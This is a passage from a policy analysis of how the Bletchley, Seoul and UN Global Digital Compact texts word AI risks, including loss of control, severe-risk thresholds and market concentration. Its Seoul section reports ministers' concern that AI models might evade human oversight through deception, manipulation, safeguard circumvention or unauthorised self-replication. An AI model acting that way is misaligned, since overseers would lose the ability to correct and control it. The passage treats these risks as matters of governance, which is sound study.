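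### Existential risk and present harms

Critics disagreed about which AI risks the summit should have focused on. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, four British national academies asked governments to address both AI's immediate effects on people's lives and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". Others thought the longer-term concerns had already received too much attention. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, one academic wrote that killer robots were "not top of my worry list" and that "hype is harmful", and listed disinformation and biased public services among the problems to solve. Meyer reported that civil society groups complained the organisers had shut them out.

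The words "existential" and "extinction" are not in the declaration. Present harms have their own paragraph, which covers fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and in it governments affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". On frontier risks, they affirmed only that "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of possible responses was especially urgent. The declaration's verbs are therefore firmer on present harms than on catastrophe, although the agenda for further work at the end is about frontier risk. The critics' complaint is fair as a description of the summit and that agenda, but less so of the text as a whole.

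Other critics thought the declaration lacked substance. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed it as "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* found it "relatively thin on detail" and mentioned concerns about the dominance of great powers and very rich companies. Meyer was kinder, because he thought a first attempt by rivals with different legal systems was unlikely to produce many firm commitments. He considered the declaration a good summary of what governments then understood about AI.

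### The chair's summary

On 2 November the UK government published its own statement, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which did not need the other governments' agreement. The phrase "loss of control" reappears there. The UK wrote that participants had recognised that harms from misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability were "particularly pressing". In a passage on its new AI Safety Institute, the UK also placed loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all".

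The roundtable summaries, which the UK also published as chair, are blunter. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the session on loss of control. Its participants concluded that existing models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control. But they found too little evidence to rule out an "existential threat" from future models. They suggested that restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause", might be suitable. Participants in the session on AI's effects on society called those effects an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

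The chair's summary also records policies that would have been hard to get into the declaration:

- Governments might require developers to prove a model safe before they deploy it.
- Officials might test models early in training as well as before release.
- AI in critical infrastructure might need an "infallible off-switch".

Participants agreed only to return to these ideas at later summits.

The declaration and the chair's summary had the same host and came out a day apart, so the need for agreement may well explain why only the summary mentions loss of control. Two facts complicate this explanation. The summary reports what "participants" thought, and the roughly 150 people present included company executives and academics, so no government had to adopt the phrase as its own. The UK's draft also contained "issues of control" two weeks earlier, so the UK may have softened the term before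 anyone objected, perhaps because it expected objections.

On 2 November a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further, joining leading AI companies in backing government-led testing of new models before release. The UK government recorded this in a third document, *Safety Testing* (2023). The group did not include China or India. According to Meyer, the UK's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions where like-minded countries were working together.

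## The Seoul texts, 2024

Six months after Bletchley, the UK and South Korea co-hosted a second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments issued three texts, and AI companies issued a set of promises. In one of the government texts, ministers recognised that AI models might "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission. This wording is much more specific than Bletchley's "issues of control", but the ministers did not use the word "catastrophic". China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, endorsed none of the three government texts.

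### Who endorsed which text

| Text | Date | Endorsers | Specific dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | None |
| Statement of Intent on AI safety science | 21 May | The same leaders | None |
| Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons, evading oversight |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | None, though they refer to "severe risks" |

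The leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), is short and general. The G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU endorsed it. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and supported putting the G7's Hiroshima code into practice. For the companies' commitments, they used "note", about the weakest verb available.

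The annex to that declaration, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), concerns AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The leaders wanted to link them in a network and share information about models and safety incidents. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that seven jurisdictions had an institute or something like one by October 2024. All seven had endorsed the annex. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, so they could not order a company to act if they found a dangerous ability in its model.

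MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. Brazil and Ireland were the only other countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministers' text, although the EU's endorsement covered Ireland in a sense. Mexico and New Zealand endorsed the ministers' text after not endorsing the Bletchley Declaration.

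One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Samsung, according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These commitments are easy to confuse with the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), in which technology companies acknowledged their role in building up the AI industry and supporting social progress.

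### What ministers wrote about control

The table compares the Bletchley Declaration with the ministers' text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "Capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Replaced |
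| How control might fail | Not described | "Safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation" | Added |
| Scale of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks" | Replaced |
| Weapons | Special concern about "biotechnology" | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | Replaced |
| Cybersecurity | Special concern | Not mentioned | Dropped |

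The Bletchley wording could cover a chatbot that replies in the wrong language, but the Seoul wording could not, because it requires evasion and the chatbot has only misunderstood a request. The Seoul ministers also listed things to look for when testing a model, while anyone using the Bletchley sentence would have had to decide what counted as an "issue of control".

The ministers' list also improves on the G7 code's item on self-copying, which would cover even a copy made on an engineer's orders. The ministers limited their concern to copying "without explicit human approval or permission", which is the kind people worry about.

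The ministers also used the phrase "capability or propensity". A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. In its discussion paper before Bletchley, the UK had argued that a system would need both the ability to reduce human control and a disposition to do so. The ministers' "or" sets a lower bar for concern, and one that is easier to test, because a model that could deceive its overseers would count even if nobody had ever seen it try.

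It is odd that governments accepted this wording so soon after Bletchley, where negotiators had removed a clause about AI that might "seek to increase their own influence", perhaps because it attributed ambitions to software. A propensity to deceive people and escape their supervision implies almost as much ambition, and 25 of the countries that endorsed the Bletchley text also endorsed this one.

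A model can evade oversight without causing a lasting loss of control, for example by hiding its actions for an afternoon until someone notices and switches it off. The ministers described how a system might evade oversight but not what would follow if nobody could regain control of it. An AFP report in Dawn, *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit* (2024), did mention control, describing the danger as AI's "ability to dodge human control".

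The sentence is also heavily hedged, since severe risks "could" come from a "potential" capability and the ministers wanted more empirical data. But they also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly agentic models (those that can carry out long tasks on their own). At Bletchley, governments had only encouraged developers to be open about their plans to prevent "issues of control".

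The text is narrower on weapons than the G7 code, which also covers nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks. The ministers cite the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons, so they may have preferred to stay close to treaties. But they also cite a UN Security Council resolution that covers nuclear weapons, so that can't be the whole reason.

### "Severe risk" and the promise on thresholds

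The ministers did not define "severe", a term researchers were already using. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, which addressed capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". "Severe" is milder than "catastrophic", since a harm can be severe without being a catastrophe.

The research paper uses the term "dangerous capabilities" for capabilities that pose severe risks. Bletchley's negotiators had removed the word "dangerous" from the UK's draft. The Seoul ministers did not restore it, but their phrase "capabilities that could pose severe risks" expresses the same idea.

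The ministers then promised to identify thresholds for severe risk. A threshold is a level of ability or risk at which a model needs special treatment. For example, a government might decide that the risk becomes severe once a model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The ministers wanted thresholds for the risk "absent appropriate mitigations", so a model could cross one even if its developer had installed good safeguards. They suggested that risk assessments consider factors such as a model's propensities, its foreseeable misuse and how many people it reaches.

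The promise is in the closing part of the Ministerial Statement. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds and define the relevant capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The wording weakens the obligation because it commits the ministers only to a plan and an ambition to develop proposals for others to consider. A government could argue that it had met this obligation by sending an official to one workshop.

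The promise is also slightly circular. The thresholds were supposed to mark the point where risk becomes severe, but "severe" had no definition, so in practice the ministers were promising to work out what the word meant.

The UK government described the result more generously. Its closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, says countries agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' promise does not include the word "shared", and each country could have kept it by proposing its own thresholds. The announcement also says countries "committed" to working with companies on safeguards against evasion, but the ministers had only acknowledged that prevention was necessary.

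### "Intolerable" risk in the companies' commitments

The companies promised more than the governments did. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the French summit, and the framework would work roughly as follows:

1. The company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigated them.
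2. It tests its models and monitors how close they are to a threshold.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold.
4. If no safeguards can do so, it does not develop or deploy the model "at all".

"Severe" describes how large a risk is, while "intolerable" means that no one should accept it. A risk can be severe but still tolerable. For example, many people think the risks of major surgery are worth taking when the alternative is worse. Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, distinguished between companies, which would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries, which would set thresholds "where risks become severe". The governments did not say what they would do when a model crossed one of their thresholds.

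The verbs also differ. Companies "undertake", "will" and "commit", while ministers "recognise", "plan" and "acknowledge". Diplomats avoid "undertake" because it is a treaty verb, but companies could use it because they cannot make treaties.

The companies' promise is weaker than its wording suggests, however, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The government of the country where a company has its headquarters is involved only "as appropriate". Zhipu.ai might therefore consult Beijing and OpenAI might consult Washington, and the two could reach different conclusions about the same ability. Yi Zeng, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, welcomed the commitments but warned that thresholds "need to be interoperable". Bengio also welcomed them and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

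The companies' commitments drew on frameworks of this kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to Ritchie and colleagues. As with the White House's list and the G7 code, officials were asking the industry to accept what its leading firms had already accepted.

But the Seoul texts reverse another pattern from Hiroshima, where the text for companies named specific dangers and the more general principles did not. At Seoul, the governments named weapons and evasion, while the companies named neither. A company could therefore sign without agreeing about which risks were severe. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, endorsed the commitments while praising a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns", and listed disinformation, data security and bias among them.

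### Why the ministers could be more specific

No draft of the three government texts is available to compare with the adopted versions. According to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), EU member states saw drafts on 8 May and sent written comments, and revised versions followed on 13 May. The hosts had told the EU only "at a late stage" that they wanted signatures. The register entry in the Austrian Parliament's *Information from the Commission to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) lists all three revised drafts but marks them "LIMITE", the EU's label for documents with restricted circulation.

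Only the drafts' titles are public. On 13 May the ministers' text was titled "Ministerial Joint Statement", and by 22 May the title had gained the words "Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity". The ministers' published remarks cover the results but not who asked for which wording, so the explanations below are based on comparing the adopted texts.

The ministers' group at Seoul was almost as large as Bletchley's, with 27 countries instead of 28, so its size probably did not make it easier to agree on specific dangers. The group was also still varied, with members including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but it did not include China. If China was the government that objected to the clause about influence-seeking AI at Bletchley, its absence would explain why similar wording was adopted six months later.

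There is little evidence for this. China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and within four months of Seoul a Chinese standards committee published a draft safety framework that covered the loss of human control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 update made preventing loss of control a principle. Still, a government may accept in its own guidance what it would refuse to sign abroad, and China may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to these passages.

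The leaders' declaration is better evidence, and it suggests that leaving China out was not enough to produce specific wording. China did not endorse it either, and its eleven endorsers were a much smaller and more like-minded group than the ministers' 28, yet it names no specific danger.

The Seoul summit produced several texts instead of one. At Bletchley, a single declaration had to cover everything, and the more specific ideas ended up in a chair's summary that no other government had to endorse. The Seoul hosts gave leaders a session on innovation, inclusivity and the Bletchley commitments, and ministers a session on safety, sustainability and resilience. The leaders could therefore keep their text general and leave the detail to the ministers.

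This explanation fits the difference between the two government texts better than China's absence does, because China endorsed neither text, and both had the same co-hosts and came out within a day of each other. The split between the texts also resembles the G7's division between general principles and a detailed code. But the explanation covers where the specific wording went, not why ministers agreed to it. The ministers' text also wasn't a specialist document, since its sections on innovation and inclusivity cover subjects such as public services, low-power chips and digital literacy.

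The ministers may not have debated the wording much at their session. Asia Business Daily counted 19 countries there, including China, which did not endorse the text. If that count is right, at least nine of the 27 endorsing countries did not attend, and diplomats must have settled most of the text beforehand.

The UK, which co-chaired the summit with South Korea, had wanted loss of control on the agenda since before Bletchley. The list of ways to evade oversight reads like a shorter version of the UK's 2023 discussion paper, which covered manipulation, hacking and spreading across computer networks. South Korea had other priorities, and President Yoon Suk Yeol proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). Korean coverage, such as Maeil Business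 Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, presented the addition of innovation and inclusiveness as the main achievement. An arrangement in which each host got the passages it cared about would explain the ministers' text fairly well.

The UK's influence alone can't explain the stronger wording on control, because the UK was also the sole host at Bletchley, where that wording was weaker. Most likely, the UK raised the subject and a separate ministerial text left room for the detail. It probably helped that the G7 members had already agreed to language about self-copying models the previous October.

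### Competition and concentration

None of the four texts contains the word "competition" or "concentration". The interim version of Bengio's report has a section on market concentration, and the ministers noted the report's publication, so "concentration" counts as dropped relative to the expert text.

The nearest passage is in the ministers' section on innovation, where they are "committed" to making AI resources easier to obtain for small firms, startups, universities "and even individuals". "Committed" is firmer than any verb they used about severe risks. But as with Bletchley's "digital divide", better access need not weaken the largest companies. A government could help a thousand startups rent computing power, with all of the money going to the same three cloud providers. The ministers presented access as a way to encourage innovation and did not address who would sell it.

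The safety texts could even add to the concentration of power. Ritchie and colleagues note that critics of frontier AI regulation feared it would centralise power. The Seoul commitments are voluntary and apply only to the most capable models, which limits the danger, but they let some of the world's largest companies decide which risks are intolerable. Among the signatories, Nick Clegg of Meta came closest to addressing concentration when he wrote, in a statement promoting his company's freely downloadable models, that "democratizing access" was essential for innovation.

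## The Global Digital Compact and its UN follow-up, 2024–2026

The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, addresses market concentration, which the Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul texts do not mention. It treats tackling "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" as a condition for including everyone in the digital economy. The phrase is a warning that negotiators added after the first draft. No version of the Compact contains "loss of control" or "catastrophic", and its passages on AI risk grew narrower over successive drafts.

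The Compact also covers internet access, data and human rights online. It is an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. According to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* web page, the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations as co-facilitators. They had to find wording that 193 governments could accept.

### The advisory body's reports

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. It published an interim report that December and a final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Both list power concentration among AI's risks to economies. For the final report, the body also asked AI experts how much they worried about various risks, including people losing control of autonomous agents and wealth and power becoming more concentrated. The body was more guarded about catastrophe. It thought governments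 might need an institution with enforcement powers if the risks became more serious, but did not recommend one yet.

Most of the advice in both reports is about institutions. The interim report sets out seven functions for international governance. The first is to assess AI's future directions and implications regularly. The co-facilitators took this almost word for word, and from the first revision onwards governments promise to "assess the future directions and implications" of AI. The sixth function is to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. No version of the Compact includes a system for reporting incidents or responding to emergencies. The closest provision, a request that a scientific panel give "early warning", was removed after six weeks.

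The final report leaked on 2 July 2024, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a bulletin from the registry for German web addresses. It reportedly had seven recommendations:

- a scientific panel modelled on the UN's climate panel
- a policy dialogue
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network for building countries' AI skills
- a global fund
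- a framework for AI data
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat

All seven have at least a rough counterpart in the Compact's zero draft, which came out three months before the leak. The final report can't have been the source of that draft, though the two may well have drawn on the same discussions inside the UN.

### The AI chapter from draft to draft

The UN published more of this negotiation than any AI summit host has published of its own. The table compares the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) with *Global Digital Compact: rev. 1*, *Global Digital Compact: rev. 2*, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) and the adopted text. The fourth revision, of 27 August, shares a row with the adopted text because the AI chapter did not change in substance between them.

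| Version | Objective 5 | What AI might affect | Human oversight | The scientific panel's reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | "Govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity" | "All societies and individuals" | Not mentioned | Every six months, with "early warning" if necessary |
| Rev. 1, 15 May | "Strengthen international governance of emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for the benefit of humanity" | "All societies and individuals" | A general principle | Reports, with no timetable |
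| Rev. 2, 26 June | "Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence and emerging technologies for the benefit of humanity" | "Sustainable development and the wellbeing and rights of individuals" | A principle and a promise about AI | Annual |
| Rev. 3, 11 July | "Enhance international governance of Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of humanity" | As in Rev. 2 | As in Rev. 2 | Not mentioned |
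| Rev. 4 and adopted text | As in Rev. 3 | As in Rev. 2 | As in Rev. 2 | Not mentioned |

The original objective was close to the title of the advisory body's final report. The new wording counts as softened because to "govern" a technology is to control what people do with it, while a government could claim to have "enhanced international governance" just by attending a conference. The co-facilitators seem to have made the change in a hurry, because the first revision has "Strengthen" in its list of objectives and "Enhance" in the chapter heading. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) used "Enhance" when it reported the change, and later drafts kept that word.

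The wording on the UN's own role in AI governance also became weaker across the drafts. The role was "central" in the zero draft, "vital" in the first revision, "critical" in the second and "important" in the third. The practical difference between "vital" and "critical" is hard to see, but the repeated changes suggest that the choice of word mattered to someone.

### How the risk passages narrowed

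The strongest warning in any version of the Compact is that emerging technologies are creating "new risks for humanity", some of them not yet known. This is the closest the Compact comes to mentioning catastrophic risk, but the wording is broad enough to cover anything from a new kind of fraud to human extinction. The sentence opened the AI chapter in the zero draft. The first revision moved it to the preamble of a text that is mostly about connecting people to the internet. Negotiators kept it there to the end, almost unchanged, so under the report's five outcomes it counts as retained, though in a less prominent place.

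The AI chapter was then left with a milder sentence about the need to "assess and address" AI's impact. In the second revision, negotiators replaced "all societies" with "sustainable development" in the list of things AI might affect. The new wording could still cover a catastrophe, since one would harm the wellbeing of individuals, but a new reader would think of lost jobs and biased decisions before a collapsing power grid.

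The third revision confined the whole Compact to "the non-military domain". Earlier drafts had used the phrase only in particular passages, such as those on cybersecurity training. A participant in a mailing-list thread begun by Alexander (2024) noticed the change and asked what a military domain was, and whether it would include "national security interests". The Compact does not define the term. The exclusion matters for catastrophic risk because the UK's discussion paper before Bletchley described control over military systems as one route to catastrophe. Javier Surasky, an analyst who followed the negotiations on a blog, pointed out in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) that the same revision removed a warning that manipulated information could endanger international peace and security.

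The safety wording also weakened between drafts. The zero draft proposed a yearly dialogue that would bring together experts, including those from government AI safety institutes, and promote safety standards developed through "national AI Safety Summits". This could have brought the vocabulary of the Bletchley and Seoul summits into the UN. The first revision dropped the reference to the summits but kept a meeting of officials responsible for AI safety. The second opened the dialogue to member states in general but still promised support for compatible "safety standards as well as risk management". The third replaced that promise with one to share best practices. The adopted text does ask standards bodies to uphold safety, along with reliability, sustainability and human rights.

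By contrast, human oversight was absent from the zero draft and added later. The first revision added "effective human oversight" to the Compact's principles, the second added a promise to promote "robust human oversight of AI systems", and both phrases remained in the adopted text. They are the closest the Compact comes to addressing loss of control, and they mainly address the passive kind, in which people stop checking what a system does. The Compact leaves out the possibility that a model might resist oversight, although the Seoul ministers had written about models that might evade it.

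The governments that mattered most had not ruled out the two missing terms. The United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had all endorsed "catastrophic" at Bletchley less than five months before the zero draft, so the word was available as agreed language. But the co-facilitators had newer wording to borrow, from a US-sponsored resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development that the General Assembly had adopted in March 2024. The zero draft, written within days of the resolution, uses the same three adjectives, which are also in the title of the White House's 2023 commitments. The resolution had the support of the whole Assembly, which the Bletchley Declaration did not. Global Partners Digital (2024), a civil society group, recommended the resolution to the negotiators as "an important precedent".

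The published drafts show no attempt to insert either term. It seems more likely that nobody pressed for them than that somebody blocked them, although a government could have proposed them in a written amendment that didn't appear in any published draft.

### How market power got in

Neither the zero draft's ten principles nor its chapter on the digital economy mentions concentration or market power. The chapter treats exclusion as a lack of access, skills and suitable laws. One principle expresses the hope that businesses "regardless of size" will benefit from digital technology, but it does not suggest that large businesses might be an obstacle to smaller ones.

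Critics noticed the omission within weeks. In a submission of 18 April, Global Partners Digital asked for explicit recognition of the problem, arguing that market dominance can harm human rights by limiting people's choices about where to get information and how to express themselves. Bot Populi, an online magazine, said the zero draft fell short on several issues, including the concentration of power in the digital economy. The South Centre (2024), a research organisation run by developing countries, noted that the draft widened digital cooperation to include these countries' share of the gains from innovation, but the draft did not mention who already held those gains.

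The wording arrived in the first revision, on 15 May, in a new principle headed "Equitable". The same revision added a sentence on data.

| Version | Market power | Concentration of data |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Not mentioned | Access and benefits are "unequally distributed" |
| Rev. 1 | "Inclusion" requires tackling it | "Asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it" |
| Rev. 2 | "Meaningful inclusion" requires tackling it | Retained in a shorter sentence |
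| Rev. 3 | "Equitable and meaningful inclusion" requires tackling it | Dropped |
| Adopted text | As in Rev. 3 | Not mentioned |

Civil society groups described the first revision as progress. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024) credited it with "incorporating the imperative to address the concentration of market power", and said this made the Compact more ambitious than the zero draft.

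The government that asked for the phrase is harder to identify. The co-facilitators probably did not add it because of campaigners' submissions alone, and the obvious candidates are members of the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly with China. G77 delegates had welcomed the zero draft for including some of their proposals and asked for more time to study it. On 16 May, the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) thanked the co-facilitators for cutting the text down from more than 70 pages. The zero draft had been 13 pages long and the first revision was 14. The longer text in between was presumably full of governments' amendments, and probably included the request to mention market power. A request from the G77 would fit the group's interests, but the attribution is an inference from timing.

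The data sentence did not last as long. On 31 May the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024) proposed deleting the opening of the paragraph that contained it. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, objected to the claim that data governance had developed in a "fragmented and uncoordinated" way, arguing that many countries already agreed on the core principles of privacy law. It did not object to the point about concentration. According to Surasky, the second revision kept a shorter version of both ideas in one sentence, and the third deleted that sentence. If governments shared the Internet Society's reasoning, they deleted the warning about concentrated data because they objected to the claim next to it.

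The principle on market power only got longer during drafting. By the third revision, it required inclusion to be "equitable and meaningful" and stated that unequal benefits must not "impede the full achievement of sustainable development". The principle directly before it, however, lost a sentence stating that digital infrastructure consumes substantial resources and produces significant carbon emissions. That sentence was still in the text in July but is not in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* as adopted.

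The wording on market power may have survived because it commits states to so little. "Requires tackling" is strong, but the sentence does not say who should act. The commitments on the digital economy offer small businesses help to "access and compete", and the third revision added "fair competition" to a list of what good laws promote. None of them calls for action by a competition authority or for dominant companies to share data or computing power. Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* makes this complaint, and the chapter's text supports it.

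The phrase is also broader than market concentration in AI. It covers search engines and online shops as well as chips and AI models, and "technological capacity" could refer to rich countries or rich companies. A government that dislikes American technology firms can read it as a criticism of them, while the United States can read it as a remark about development. Even so, it explicitly mentions concentration, which the leaders and ministers at Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul had not done.

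### Two broken silences

The co-facilitators tried twice to close the negotiation by silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. They circulated the third revision on Friday 12 July 2024 and gave governments until three o'clock the following Tuesday to object, according to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses.

More than ten governments and blocs objected to the text, including some that usually oppose each other at the UN. DENIC listed the United States, the EU, Russia and the G77 among them, and Surasky added Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Western governments disliked the new institutions the text would create and its chapters on data and AI. According to Surasky, the United States and China opposed each other on AI, the EU wanted more restrictions than either, and developing countries wanted AI treated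 as a global good.

Veni Markovski of ICANN told a mailing list that objections reopened only the passages they concerned, and that only member states could take part in the talks that followed. The main reopened passages were on internet governance, AI and follow-up. The principle on market power was not among them, although a government that wanted it removed could have objected at this stage.

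The third revision was the first that the co-facilitators did not publish. Campaigners complained about this in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), and outsiders had to work from a leaked copy. The UN's website now lists the revision.

Six weeks of talks produced a fourth revision, which went out on 27 August with a deadline two days later. This time Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India objected, to more than twenty paragraphs in all, according to Surasky (2024). Their objections to the AI chapter covered:

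- the participation of non-governmental groups
- the promise to assess AI's future directions
- the promise to make national approaches compatible
- the scientific panel and the dialogue
- the money for developing countries' AI skills

None of the reported objections concerned how much the chapter said about risk. The objectors did want to restore a passage saying that technology companies should respect the laws of the countries where they operate. That complaint is about companies' power as a threat to governments rather than to competitors or customers.

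By then the negotiators had spent much of their effort on funding. The zero draft proposed a global fund for AI with a target of 100 million dollars. The second revision removed the amount, and the third replaced the fund with an invitation to the Secretary-General to "develop innovative financing options". The fourth changed the invitation to a request, specified that the financing would be voluntary, and told the Secretary-General to consider the advisory body's recommendation for a fund. The negotiators had therefore read the experts' advice, and they cited the advisory body by name on finance.

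On 9 September, instead of trying a third silence procedure, the co-facilitators sent the President of the General Assembly a text that differed in substance from the rejected one only in its paragraph on internet shutdowns. In *Global Digital Compact*, Surasky (2024) took this to mean that they had given up on agreement, and expected the Compact to go to a vote.

On 22 September 2024, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future stating that the UN must not intervene in countries' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo moved that the General Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). China abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves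 from the Compact, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, but this did not change its wording.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Compact, member states promised a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but left the details to further negotiation. The General Assembly settled those details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which it also adopted without a vote.

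In the zero draft, the panel was to issue reports every six months, give early warnings and support common "AI definitions and taxonomies". Its work on definitions might have helped the Seoul ministers, who had promised thresholds for "severe" risk without defining "severe". The first revision kept the definitions and added measures to reduce risks. The second dropped both and replaced the aim of "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding", which is less demanding because people can understand a question better and still disagree about the answer.

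The drafts differed on whether the panel would assess opportunities as well as risks. The zero draft and first revision included both, the second revision mentioned only "impact and risk", and the third restored "opportunity". Comparing only the first and last versions would miss this change.

Under the resolution, the panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. It presents one summary report a year to the Dialogue, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution restored the yearly report and the link between the panel and the Dialogue, both of which negotiators had removed from the Compact in the summer of 2024. It did not restore early warning, which appears in the Compact only in the chapter on data, where it concerns disasters such as floods. A yearly report is a poor substitute for early warning when companies release new models every few months, although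 nothing prevents the panel's members from speaking up between reports.

The resolution does not use "loss of control", "catastrophic" or "market concentration". It repeats the Compact's restriction to non-military AI. Its topics for the Dialogue include safe, secure and trustworthy systems, human rights, gaps in countries' AI capacity, and human oversight. A delegate could raise loss of control under safe, secure and trustworthy systems or under human oversight. The only topics that might cover market concentration are those on AI's economic effects and on open-source models.

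When the panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, Bengio, its co-chair, spoke of "catastrophic" harm from AI. Governments had created the panel but had kept that word out of the Compact and the resolution. His use of it is limited evidence of a change at the UN, because he had been using such language for years. The panel's report is also an expert text, so no government has endorsed its vocabulary.

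The Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva the same month, alongside an annual AI conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Under the resolution, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, as the UK did at Bletchley, so delegates did not have to negotiate a declaration. In preparation, telecommunications officials from EU governments saw a presentation on the Dialogue on 28 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Implementation of the GDC* (2026), but the public version of that document omits the slides.

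### The United States and the UN process

American policy changed more than the wording did over these two years. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. In July it was among the states that objected to the Compact's third revision under the silence procedure, but in September it let the Compact pass. The Biden administration evidently wanted the UN to discuss AI, within limits.

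The Trump administration objected to the project itself. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

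Both objections concerned who should govern AI, not how to describe its risks, so the panel would have met the same opposition even if it had promised never to mention catastrophe. By 2026 the UN texts also had little left for an American negotiator to soften, since the resolution does not allow the panel to prescribe policy and the Compact's one sentence on market power includes no commitment.

Governments are due to review the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The zero draft proposed a review every two years from the 80th session, with governments adopting a "Progress Declaration" each time. On that schedule, they would have been negotiating new wording on AI by September 2026, within weeks of the panel's preliminary report.

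## The Paris statement, 2025

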